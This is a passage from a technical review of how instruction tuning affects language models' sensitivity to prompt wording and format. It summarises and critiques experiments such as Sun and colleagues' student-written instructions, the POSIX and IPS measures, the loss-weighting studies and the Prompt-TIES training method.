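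Without examples, T0's base model, T5+LM, barely beat guessing, so Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned both models on a few labelled items. With 16 items, the 11-billion-parameter T5+LM did significantly better with proper instructions than with misleading prompts, whether those described a similar task or an unrelated one. For T0, only the difference from unrelated-task prompts was significant. Webson and Pavlick therefore call T0 "somewhat too robust", because tuning made it more accurate and more consistent across prompts but also less responsive to what the prompts meant. The evidence that tuning made it less responsive is thin, because at 3 billion parameters the base and tuned models each did significantly better with proper instructions than with one kind of misleading prompt, but not the other.

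Using a larger model did not solve the problem either. Given 16 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better with proper instructions than with irrelevant or misleading ones. Webson and Pavlick report similar results on HANS.

The words used as labels mattered more than the instruction. The smaller T0 learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper instruction answered with "cat" or "dog". It also learned more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although the two pairs mean nearly the same thing.

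### More prompts for each tuning dataset

If a model depends on familiar wording, more varied wording during tuning should help. Sanh and colleagues tested this by tuning copies of T5+LM on the same datasets for the same number of steps, but with different numbers of prompts. They used one prompt per dataset for one copy, an average of 5.7 for another, and an average of 8.03 for T0 itself. T0's extra prompts changed the task, for example by asking for a question that fits a given answer. The researchers then tested the copies on the 11 held-out datasets and measured the spread of scores across prompts by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores.

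Tuning with one prompt per dataset raised accuracy substantially above the base model's but did not consistently narrow the spread. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median on eight of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread on seven. Adding the remaining prompts raised the median on nine and narrowed the spread on eight. The narrowing could be due to chance. If extra prompts made no difference and the datasets were independent, the spread would still narrow on at least seven of 11 about 27% of the time, and on at least eight about 11% of the time.

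Adding training datasets did less for prompt robustness. Going from 39 to 49 raised the median on all five datasets still held out, but narrowed the spread across prompts on only one. Going to 55 narrowed it on two. On ANLI the spread grew because some prompts kept doing badly while the others improved.

A narrow spread of scores across prompts can also come from guessing. GPT-3 scored near chance on RTE with nine prompts, and the interquartile range of its scores was only 1.28 points.

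T0 outperformed its base model on the held-out datasets, even though the prompts for those datasets were also new to T0. This suggests that tuning helps with unfamiliar wording too.

### 319 instructions from graduate students

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, directly compared familiar and unfamiliar wording. They asked 36 NLP graduate students to write the instructions they would use for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, a small subset of a large collection of language tasks. Of the resulting 319 instructions, the main comparison used 20 for MMLU and ten for each of 14 BIG-bench tasks.

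For the familiar wording, the researchers searched the models' tuning data for general instructions that fit each type of task, such as "Pick one category for the following text". They tested Flan-T5, T0++ and Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA tuned on 52,000 machine-written instructions. They counted the highest-scoring permitted answer as the model's choice, so a model could not lose marks for misformatting its answer.

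| Model | Accuracy, familiar wording (%) | Accuracy, new wording (%) | Loss (points) | Standard deviation across instructions, familiar | Standard deviation across instructions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
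| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The last standard deviation is an average of the paper's figures for the four task groups, because the printed total of 14.0 appears to be a misprint. The paper's text also gives larger losses than its results table. For the larger Flan-T5, the loss is 6.9 points in the text but 2.2 in the table. The average loss is over five points in the text, but the table implies 3.8.

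Every model lost accuracy, but a few tasks account for much of the loss. Alpaca lost the most on multi-class classification, where accuracy fell 15.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter version and 14.0 for the 13-billion version. That group contains only two tasks. Both versions did slightly better with the new instructions on language identification, but on Vitamin C, a fact-checking task with three labels, the smaller one fell from 51.4% to 18.1% and the larger from 54.9% to 23.6%, both below the 33% expected from guessing. Without Vitamin C, the overall losses shrink to about 1.3 points for the smaller version and 0.9 for the larger.

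T0++ had its largest loss, 11.4 points, on binary classification. Most of that came from WinoWhy, which asks whether an explanation of what a pronoun refers to is correct. T0++ scored 99.6% on WinoWhy with familiar wording and 60.9% with new wording. Both Flan-T5 models lost about 16 points on it, so wording does affect performance on this task. It has much less effect on most other tasks. On MMLU, only the smaller Alpaca lost more than a point.

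The wider spread in scores may matter more to a user than the lower average. On a task about describing computer code, the larger Flan-T5 scored 83.6% with familiar instructions (standard deviation 1.7 points) and averaged 72.9% with the students' instructions (standard deviation 22.2 points), so some wordings must have produced very low scores. Unclear instructions could explain part of this, since a dozen people writing separately will produce some, while dataset builders have edited the published templates.

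Increasing model size did not eliminate the drop in scores caused by unfamiliar wording. Sun and colleagues tested five Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and the drop on MMLU was below one point at every size. On the eight question-answering tasks from BIG-bench, the average drop, calculated from the paper's task scores, was 2.0 points at 250 million parameters, 2.6 at 780 million, 2.8 at 3 billion and 3.1 at 11 billion. The 80-million-parameter model did slightly better with the new wording, but many of its scores were close to chance.

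Adding a worked example to the prompt helped somewhat. The larger Flan-T5 then scored 52.7% on MMLU with familiar instructions and 52.8% with new ones, but on WinoWhy it still scored 11 points lower with new instructions.

### A wrong instruction that the model has seen before

In a smaller experiment on seven BIG-bench tasks, Sun and colleagues gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 instructions it had seen in training, but for a different task with the same answer format. They compared these with correct instructions, both seen and new, and with nonsense instructions.

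| Instruction given to Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Familiar, from the most similar tuning task | 60.5 |
| Familiar, but for a different task | 57.4 |
| New and correct, written by students | 56.8 |
| New and correct, written by the task's designer | 56.4 |
| Nonsense | 39.3 |

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, familiar instructions for the wrong task seem to have worked about as well as correct but unfamiliar ones written by students. Sun and colleagues conclude that the wrong instructions worked better, but the lead was only 0.6 points, with standard deviations of about two points across instructions, and the wrong instructions came out ahead on just four of the seven tasks. Even a tie is surprising, since an instruction for another task should mislead a model that follows it. The model did not ignore the instructions, because its score fell by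 about 20 points when the instruction was nonsense and by even more when it was negated. The model may have used the instruction mainly to determine what kind of answer to give, and worked out the rest from the item and its answer options.

To look for a cause inside the model, the researchers also recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer as it produced its first answer token, and measured the distance between each new instruction and the nearest familiar one. The average distance was 19.8 on MMLU, where the larger Flan-T5 lost 0.5 points, and 37.9 on the BIG-bench question-answering tasks, where it lost 3.4. The two classification groups fell in between on both measures. This suggests that new wording lowers accuracy more when the model represents it less like anything in its tuning data. But a finer-grained comparison of distance and accuracy found a weak link (p = 0.08).

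### What the missing base models leave open

Sun and colleagues tested no base models, so their results show that tuned models do better with familiar wording but not that tuning made them less robust. In an invented example, a base model scores 45% with the students' instructions, and its tuned version scores 59% with them and 61% with familiar ones. Two of the 16 points gained from tuning then depend on familiar wording, and the tuned model is still far better with either wording. If the base model instead scored 62% with the students' instructions, tuning would have lowered that score by three points. The tuned model's two-point gap between wordings could also be wider or narrower than the base model's gap.

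The familiar instructions also differ from the new ones in generality, since they fit many tasks, while the students wrote most of theirs for one task. A fairer test would be to tune two copies of a base model on different halves of a set of instructions and test both copies on both halves. Each instruction would then be familiar to one copy and new to the other, so differences in quality between instructions would cancel out.

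Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, controlled the test items more tightly. They used relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence and classifies how two named people or organisations are connected. One prompt presented an item in the usual way, with a list of labels such as "per:employee_of". Another turned the same item into a multiple-choice question with options such as "[Richard Gage] is the employee of [American Institute of Architects]". The six models had seen question answering during tuning, but not relation extraction.

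Across six models and four datasets, scores were lower with the relation-extraction prompt than with the question in 18 of 24 comparisons. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 lost about 10 points of F1 on average (F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds). The 3-billion version gained 4.1 and 3.2 points on two datasets, and T0++ gained 15.0 on one. For these three models, scores also varied more across four wordings of the relation-extraction prompt than across four wordings of the question in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the variation was equal in the other.

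Holding the items fixed rules out harder items in the unfamiliar tasks as an explanation. But the two prompts differ in format as well as familiarity, and a full sentence is easier to interpret than a code like "per:employee_of". Ni and colleagues did not test a base model, which might also do better on the multiple-choice version.

### How much models learn from task definitions

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions during tuning instead of during testing. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others, each with a written definition and worked examples. In one version, they reduced the definition of each classification task to its permitted answers, such as "Label: Yes. Label: No.", and deleted the definitions of all other tasks. The resulting model did almost as well as one tuned and tested with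 full definitions.

In another version, the worked examples used in tuning had wrong answers. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, but with 200, correct examples gave a slight advantage.

Kung and Peng then measured how much of the gain from tuning could be matched by random guessing. The untuned model got 12.8% of the classification items exactly right, mostly because only 27% of its answers were permitted labels. After tuning on one item per task, 97% of its answers were permitted labels and its accuracy was about 43%. Picking a permitted label at random scores 42.6%, so nearly all of this 30-point gain could come from learning which labels are permitted. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, about nine points more than learning the permitted labels would explain.

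The experiments leave open the possibility that tuned models learn something from instructions, because each removed one source of information and left another in place. The prompts with reduced definitions still included two worked examples, which can reveal the task, and the prompts with wrong examples still included the full definition. Definitions also mattered more for generating text than for classification. When Kung and Peng simplified the definitions given to Alpaca, without further tuning, its score fell by 9.6 points on generation tasks and 3.4 on classification.

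Learning the answer format would explain why Flan-T5 coped with instructions for the wrong task, since Sun and colleagues chose instructions with the same answer format as the correct ones. It cannot fully explain why performance fell when the instructions were worded differently, because their scoring considered only permitted answers. Alpaca's below-chance results on Vitamin C must therefore come from choosing the wrong label.

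### Training on paraphrases

Sun and colleagues proposed a remedy that leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. They add a short sequence of trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, before the instruction. GPT-4 writes paraphrases of instructions from the tuning data, and training adjusts the soft prompt to minimise

L = L_answer + 0.8 · L_match

L_answer is the usual loss for predicting the correct answer, and L_match measures how much the model's output probabilities differ between the original instruction and its paraphrase.

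This raised accuracy with new wording on BIG-bench Lite by 1.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and 3.7 for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. The gap between familiar and new wording shrank from 4.2 points to 2.2 for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca. Most of the gain depended on the matching term, since a soft prompt trained on the paraphrases without it gained at most 0.3 points. Fine-tuning the whole model on the paraphrases lowered Flan-T5's accuracy with new wording by more than nine points on BIG-bench Lite. The paraphrases covered only about 1,000 sampled items, so the model may have lost some of what it had learned from its much larger tuning set.

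Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, train the whole model but act on its internal representations. Their method brings together the representations of the same item under two wordings and pushes apart those of different items under the same instruction. The loss is

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the two wordings of an item, each s⁻ is its similarity to a different item, and τ is 0.05. If there is one other item and it is just as similar, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If its similarity is lower by 0.1, the loss drops to 0.13. The second part of the method keeps the model from treating every input alike, which would make it consistent but useless. Training also keeps the ordinary loss for predicting the answer.

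Yan and colleagues compared this contrastive method with continuing Alpaca's ordinary tuning on the same data. They tested both models on ten datasets, using six new instructions for each and altered versions of those instructions. They report that the contrastive method improved accuracy by an average of 2.5 points over ordinary tuning. The gain was 4.4 points when words in the instruction were swapped for similar ones, but only 1.5 on full paraphrases. On those paraphrases, ordinary tuning raised accuracy from 52.7% to 67.9%, and the contrastive method reached 69.4%, so most of the improvement came from more training on these tasks, all of which the model had seen. On NLI, the contrastive method added 1.7 points and lowered the standard deviation across instructions only slightly, from 3.7 to 3.5.

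Other approaches may work better for some kinds of change. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites an analysis of misspelled and altered words in which repeated self-denoising worked better than aligning representations. Training on paraphrases has produced larger gains in robotics. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), training a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements on 210 phrasings of ten tasks raised its success with withheld phrasings by 27.2 points over a control, with no clear change on the original instructions. In another comparison in the same paper, the gain was only 4.8 points.

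### Later models

Rewording still affects newer models. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) took 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of whether responses obey explicit requirements such as a length limit, and had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each. A reasoning model's accuracy fell notably on the paraphrases, but a version merged with an instruction-tuned model scored 1.01 times as high on the paraphrases as on the originals. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five models on 120 tasks and found that some paraphrases raised scores, after controlling for how close the prompts were to the training data.

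*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) makes the before-and-after comparison that Sun and colleagues did not. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using the same instruction throughout training. The models were tested on paraphrases of the instruction that they had not trained on, and sensitivity was measured as the standard deviation of performance across those paraphrases.

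Before fine-tuning, sensitivity to wording fell sharply as model size increased from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning reduced it by 54–71% in the two smaller models, even though training used only one wording. At 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning caused no reliable change, but the result depended on which instruction Choi used for training. These results suggest that training on a fixed wording does not necessarily make a model more dependent on it. However, Choi trained each model on a single task, so the results may not hold for instruction tuning on many tasks, and the largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters.

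Measured sensitivity to wording also depended on the scoring method. On a product-search task, fine-tuning appeared to make the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive when Choi scored the text it generated. The increase disappeared when Choi instead compared the likelihoods of the two permitted labels, although average accuracy was similar and over 99.8% of the generated answers were valid labels.

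## Whether tuned models are more or less sensitive to prompt format than base models

Several groups have compared base models with their tuned versions on prompts that differ only in layout or wording. Some found that tuning made models less sensitive to these changes, while others found that it made them more sensitive. The results differ at least partly because the groups changed different things in the prompt and measured the effect in different ways.

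### The spread between the best and worst format

A prompt format is the layout around an item's content, such as "Passage: ... Answer: ..." or "PASSAGE ... ANSWER ...". Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing separators, spacing, capital letters and list numbering. For formats p₁ to pₙ and a dataset D, with m as accuracy, they define

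spread = max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D)

Testing every format on every item takes a lot of compute, so the FormatSpread method tests formats on small batches and uses the results to decide which format to try next. It uses half its budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst.

A model can improve on average without its spread changing, as in this invented example.

| Invented accuracies (%) | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | Mean | Spread |
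|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 | 54 | 56 | 60 | 55 | 10 |
| Tuned | 70 | 74 | 76 | 80 | 75 | 10 |

The tuned model scores higher with its worst format than the base model does with its best, but its scores still vary by 10 points across formats. If the spread were divided by the mean score, the tuned model would look less sensitive to format than the base model, at 13% compared with 18%.

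Sclar and colleagues tested Llama 2 at three sizes, Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version, and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Large spreads remained in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, in the tuned Falcon, and when the prompt contained five worked examples instead of one. Trying more formats can only widen the spread, so the spreads measured with ten formats are lower bounds. The evidence on tuning comes from one pair of models, in which tuning did not remove sensitivity to format, and it doesn't establish whether tuning increased or reduced that sensitivity.

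The choice of format can also change which model scores higher, so a comparison of model sizes that uses a single format can rank them wrongly. In 14% of cases where either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format.

The spread misses changes that cancel out across items. Suppose one format gets items 1 to 7 right out of ten, and another gets items 4 to 10 right. Both score 70%, so the spread is zero, but the result changes on six of the ten items. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measures this with

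ρ = 1 − (global span / local span)

The global span is the ordinary spread. The local span is the best score minus the worst on each item, averaged over all items. In the example, the local span is 0.6 and ρ is 1. Across 11 test datasets and four models trained in various ways, ρ averaged 54%, and it exceeded 70% on ANLI. The best prompt on ANLI therefore depended mostly on the item, and comparing average scores would miss most of the instability.

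### A measure that uses probabilities

Accuracy also says little about how a model behaves when it is wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a prompt is steadier than one that gives a different wrong answer each time, although both score zero. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose an index that does not use the correct answer at all. The model receives N prompts with the same intent, x₁ to x_N, and writes a response yⱼ to each. The index then measures how much the probability of each response changes under the other prompts:

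ψ = [1 / N(N − 1)] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |ln [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

Here Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ. POSIX is the average of ψ over all sets of prompts in a dataset, and a lower value means the model is less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

For example, a model might answer "B" to two prompts, with a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.45 under the other. Both terms in the sum equal ln 2, so ψ is 0.69, even though the answer does not change and the spread in accuracy is zero.

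Chatterjee and colleagues tested four released pairs of base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They made 60 versions of each prompt, taking multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 5,000 open-ended writing prompts from the Alpaca tuning data.

| POSIX, base → tuned | MMLU, new template | MMLU, paraphrase | Alpaca, new template | Alpaca, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
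| Llama 3 8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

The tuned model was less sensitive than the base model to template changes in six of the eight comparisons and equally sensitive in another. It was more sensitive to changes in wording in seven of the eight, and to misspellings in the same number. Tuning seems to have made these models less sensitive to layout but more sensitive to wording. The variation reported around the averages is often larger than the difference between the two models in a pair, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any one comparison.

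Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that neither tuning nor adding parameters necessarily lowers prompt sensitivity, but that including even one worked example almost always does. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a similar result on size by Cao and colleagues. Llama 2 Chat performed better on average at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, but its standard deviation across prompts was also slightly higher, at 0.156 compared with 0.133.

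### Changing the loss used in tuning

In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) isolated instruction tuning from other post-training by doing their own tuning of five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The instruction datasets were LIMA (1,000 examples), Alpaca-Cleaned (52,000) and a sample of Tülu-v2 (150,000).

They also varied the loss, giving separate weights to errors on the prompt and on the response:

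L = −(1/T) [λ_p Σ ln P(prompt token) + λ_r Σ ln P(response token)]

Each probability depends on the preceding tokens, and T is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. Conventional tuning counts only the response, so it sets λ_p to 0 and λ_r to 1. The researchers tried six values of each weight between 0 and 1, which produced 525 tuned models.

They then measured POSIX on reworded, reformatted and misspelled versions of 5,000 Alpaca prompts. Conventional tuning gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 combinations of base model and instruction set, and it often left a model more sensitive than its own base. Llama 3 8B became more sensitive with all three instruction sets. Lowering the response weight consistently reduced sensitivity, and a moderate weight gave the best balance between low sensitivity and high benchmark scores. This is the most direct evidence that instruction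 tuning can increase prompt sensitivity, because each tuned model differs from its base only in the tuning.

It is less certain why the models became more sensitive. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that giving full weight to the responses encourages a model to memorise common response patterns. They also found that conventional tuning lowered the probability that models assigned to the prompts, while the probability of the responses hardly changed except in Mistral, but this finding does not establish the cause.

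The benefit might come from training on the prompts rather than from training less on the responses. When λ_p is zero, lowering λ_r only multiplies the whole loss by a constant, and the Adam-type optimisers common in this kind of training largely cancel that factor. If the experiments used one, the response weight should matter mainly through its ratio to the prompt weight.

Llama 3 8B may also be an unusually bad case. The researchers tuned it with a learning rate four times as high as Mistral's, and changing the loss weights improved its average benchmark score by 11% to 16% over conventional tuning, so part of its sensitivity could come from a poorly suited training recipe. The test prompts came from Alpaca-Cleaned, one of the tuning sets, but that overlap cannot fully explain the result, since tuning on LIMA also made Llama 3 8B more sensitive.

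### Interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found the opposite effect of tuning with a different measure. They mask some words in a multiple-choice question and record v, the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. The interaction between two words, a and b, is the effect they have together beyond their separate effects:

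I = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

For example, "green hand" can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. The researchers calculate interactions for larger groups of words in a similar way, rescale them, and keep the strong ones. If an interaction has the value I under one template and I′ under another, its instability is

|I − I′| / [(|I| + |I′|) / 2]

Interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS) is the average of this instability over interactions, questions and pairs of templates. In one example, the question is which animal does not lay eggs. Between two equivalent templates, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" changes from 0.6242 to 0.6076, an instability of 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changes from 0.5175 to −0.0594. Because its sign changes, its instability is 2, the highest possible value.

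Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. Almost every tuned model had a lower IPS than its base model, and IPS fell with size within each model series. Adding a worked example to the prompt also lowered IPS. They report the same effects on Dolly-15k, a set of mostly open-ended tasks, when they paraphrased or reordered the instructions.

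IPS ranged from 1.27 for the tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 1.75 for a base Mistral 7B. Since the maximum is 2, even the steadiest model's interactions changed a great deal. In the models the researchers examined more closely, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Across models, IPS falls as answers become more consistent, but a low score doesn't guarantee steady answers. Qin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning for the improvement, but they compared released models, so other post-training may have contributed.

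### Further tuning on a single task

Choi's search-relevance experiment, described in the previous section, started from models that were already instruction-tuned, so it shows how additional training on one task affects sensitivity, not how a base model differs from its instruction-tuned version. Choi trained one copy of each model with a short instruction and another with a longer one that defined relevance in detail. The table gives the standard deviation of a ranking score (from 0 to 1) across ten paraphrases.

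| Qwen3 | Before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Before the extra training, the smallest model's ranking score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase, while the largest model's score already varied little.

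At 8 billion parameters, only the difference between the detailed and short training instructions was reliable (0.0103, with a 95% interval of 0.0021 to 0.0173). A second detailed instruction differed from the short one by almost the same amount. The difference was weaker but in the same direction for Gemma 2 9B, and absent for Mistral 7B, so size alone does not determine whether this kind of training helps. The instructions differed in both length and detail, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

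### Possible reasons for the disagreement

| Study | Models compared | Tasks and prompt changes | Measure | Effect of tuning on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Falcon-7B and its tuned version | 53 tasks, layout | Spread in accuracy | Large spread remains |
| Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024 | Four released pairs, 7–8 billion parameters | MMLU and Alpaca, layout and wording | POSIX | Mostly lower for layout, higher for wording |
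| Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025 | Five base models, each tuned on three datasets | Alpaca, layout and wording | POSIX | Often higher; for Llama 3 8B, higher in all three cases |
| Qin and colleagues | Base and tuned models among 50 released models | ARC and MMLU, layout; Dolly-15k, wording | IPS | Lower in almost all pairs |
| Choi | Tuned Qwen3 before and after further tuning | Search relevance, wording | Standard deviation of ranking score | 54–71% lower at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters; no reliable change at 8 billion |

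The kind of prompt change clearly matters. In the 2024 POSIX results, instruction tuning mostly made models less sensitive to new templates and more sensitive to paraphrases, with the same models and index used for both. This would explain why studies of layout tend to favour tuned models more than studies of wording do. It does not explain why Qin and colleagues found that tuned models were less sensitive to paraphrases too. Their paraphrases came from a different dataset, but the effect of the benchmark remains unclear because no experiment has applied POSIX and IPS to the same models and prompts.

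POSIX and IPS both use probabilities instead of final answers, so that choice cannot explain the conflict between them. But they respond differently to a model's confidence. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a model's log-odds for A are +1 under one prompt and −1 under another. The probability of A is 0.73 under the first prompt and 0.27 under the second, so the answer changes, and POSIX's ψ is 1. If tuning triples all the log-odds and changes nothing else, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, and ψ rises to 3. The final answers stay the same, and IPS does not change because it rescales the interactions.

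Extra confidence can also lower POSIX. If the log-odds of A are +1 and +2, the model answers A both times, and tripling them reduces ψ from 0.19 to 0.05. Greater confidence alone can therefore raise POSIX on questions where the answer changes and lower it on questions where it does not. The effect could be large, given how much tuning widened the range of answer margins in De Marez and colleagues' experiment. That it explains the published results is still conjecture, which researchers could test by adjusting each pair of models to the same level of confidence before calculating both measures.

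The way researchers extract an answer can also change the result. Sclar and colleagues found larger spreads when the generated text had to begin with the expected answer than when they ranked the permitted answers by probability. The reversal in Choi's product-search test, described in the previous section, is another example, although the standard deviations changed by half a percentage point or less. Answer extraction can't explain the conflict between POSIX and IPS, because neither measure extracts an answer from text.

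The experiments with different loss weights show that the tuning loss affects sensitivity, but the loss may not be why the studies disagree, because the released models also differ in their data and later training.

We can still only guess how chat templates affect sensitivity to prompt format. A tuned model might look more sensitive when tested on plain text, without its template. Choi used each model's own template throughout, so that experiment cannot show how much leaving it out matters. A direct test would run the same tuned model with and without its template on every version of the prompt.

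### How equivalent prompts diverge inside a model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the source of sensitivity in a model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. If two equivalent prompts produce hidden states h₀ and h₁, the change in the log-probability of a token y is approximately limited by

|ln P(y | h₁) − ln P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ ln P(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

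The first factor on the right is the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the log-probability responds to a small change in the hidden state. The second is the distance between the two hidden states. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the gradient tended to shrink in later layers, but the distance grew from near zero to about 70, and the limit rose overall. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart. They contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly brought images of the same class closer together.

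That contrast is weaker than it looks. The image classifier's vectors were all scaled to length 1, so no distance between them could exceed 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and some of the growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers rather than a wider difference in direction. The approximation also works best when the two hidden states are close, which is hard to assume at such distances. Finally, a high limit allows a large change in probability but doesn't prove that one occurs.

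Liu and Chu forced the hidden states of two equivalent prompts to match at a chosen layer, and prompt sensitivity consistently fell. This is stronger evidence that differences between the hidden states contribute to the sensitivity. They also found that the prompt template usually influenced the model's raw output scores more than the question did.

This account suggests that tuning could either raise or lower sensitivity to prompt format. Tuning might make the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts more similar, but also make its output more sensitive to the remaining differences. Measuring both effects in matched pairs of base and tuned models would show which is larger.

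### Training for steadier answers

One remedy for format sensitivity is to train on several phrasings of each item, but ordinary training averages their effects, so opposing effects partly cancel. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measured this in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 trained on all phrasings of an item at once. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging reduced the size of the update by about a fifth.

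The parameter updates for different phrasings conflict, but only partly. If three phrasings changed the parameters in random directions, at least two would disagree on 75% of the parameters, and the share would be higher with more phrasings. The actual updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they agreed more than they conflicted.

The thesis proposes a method called Prompt-TIES, which combines the updates in three steps:

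1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20% of the changes to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total.

If three phrasings call for changes of +3, +1 and −2 to one parameter, ordinary averaging gives +0.67. Because the total is positive, Prompt-TIES leaves out the −2 and averages the other two, which gives +2. A variant called Prompt-DARE removes changes at random instead of the smallest ones.

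The experiments trained base versions of Llama and Qwen3 on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, including ANLI. The main measure of steadiness was the variance of each item's score across prompts. For an item scored as right or wrong, this equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of prompts under which the model gets it right. The variance is 0.16 if the model is right under eight prompts out of ten, and 0.09 if it is right under nine. Items that a model never solves also have zero variance, so the thesis leaves them out.

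Both methods nearly halved this variance in the fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Mixing several phrasings into the training data gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance. The contrastive method of Yan and colleagues did not reliably reduce it either, nor did a method that penalises differences between a model's output probabilities under different phrasings. The thesis attributes the last two results to gains on the training tasks that did not carry over to the test tasks.

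Only the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, were fully fine-tuned. The 8-billion-parameter models were trained with LoRA, which reduces computing requirements by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. The effect of model size therefore cannot be separated from that of the training method, and full fine-tuning of a larger model with Prompt-TIES remains to be tested.

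## Sentence templates that OLMo 2 mistakes for the task

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new heuristic. If every example of a task shares a sentence pattern that other tasks lack, the model can learn to recognise the task by that pattern instead of by the prompt's meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately built training data with this flaw, fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on it and measured what they learned.

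The patterns are syntactic templates, sequences of parts of speech that recur in a body of text. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". The phrases share almost no words, but both follow the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. About 76% of the templates in model-written text also appeared in pre-training data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. An earlier OLMo model had learned the templates by its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, and later fine-tuning did not overwrite them. Models therefore learn templates long before instruction tuning, which can then tie particular templates to particular tasks.

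### Training data with one template per relation

The 2025 experiment used facts from Wikipedia, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, country and France. A template t is a misleading cue for a subject area d if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

P(t | d) ≫ P(t)

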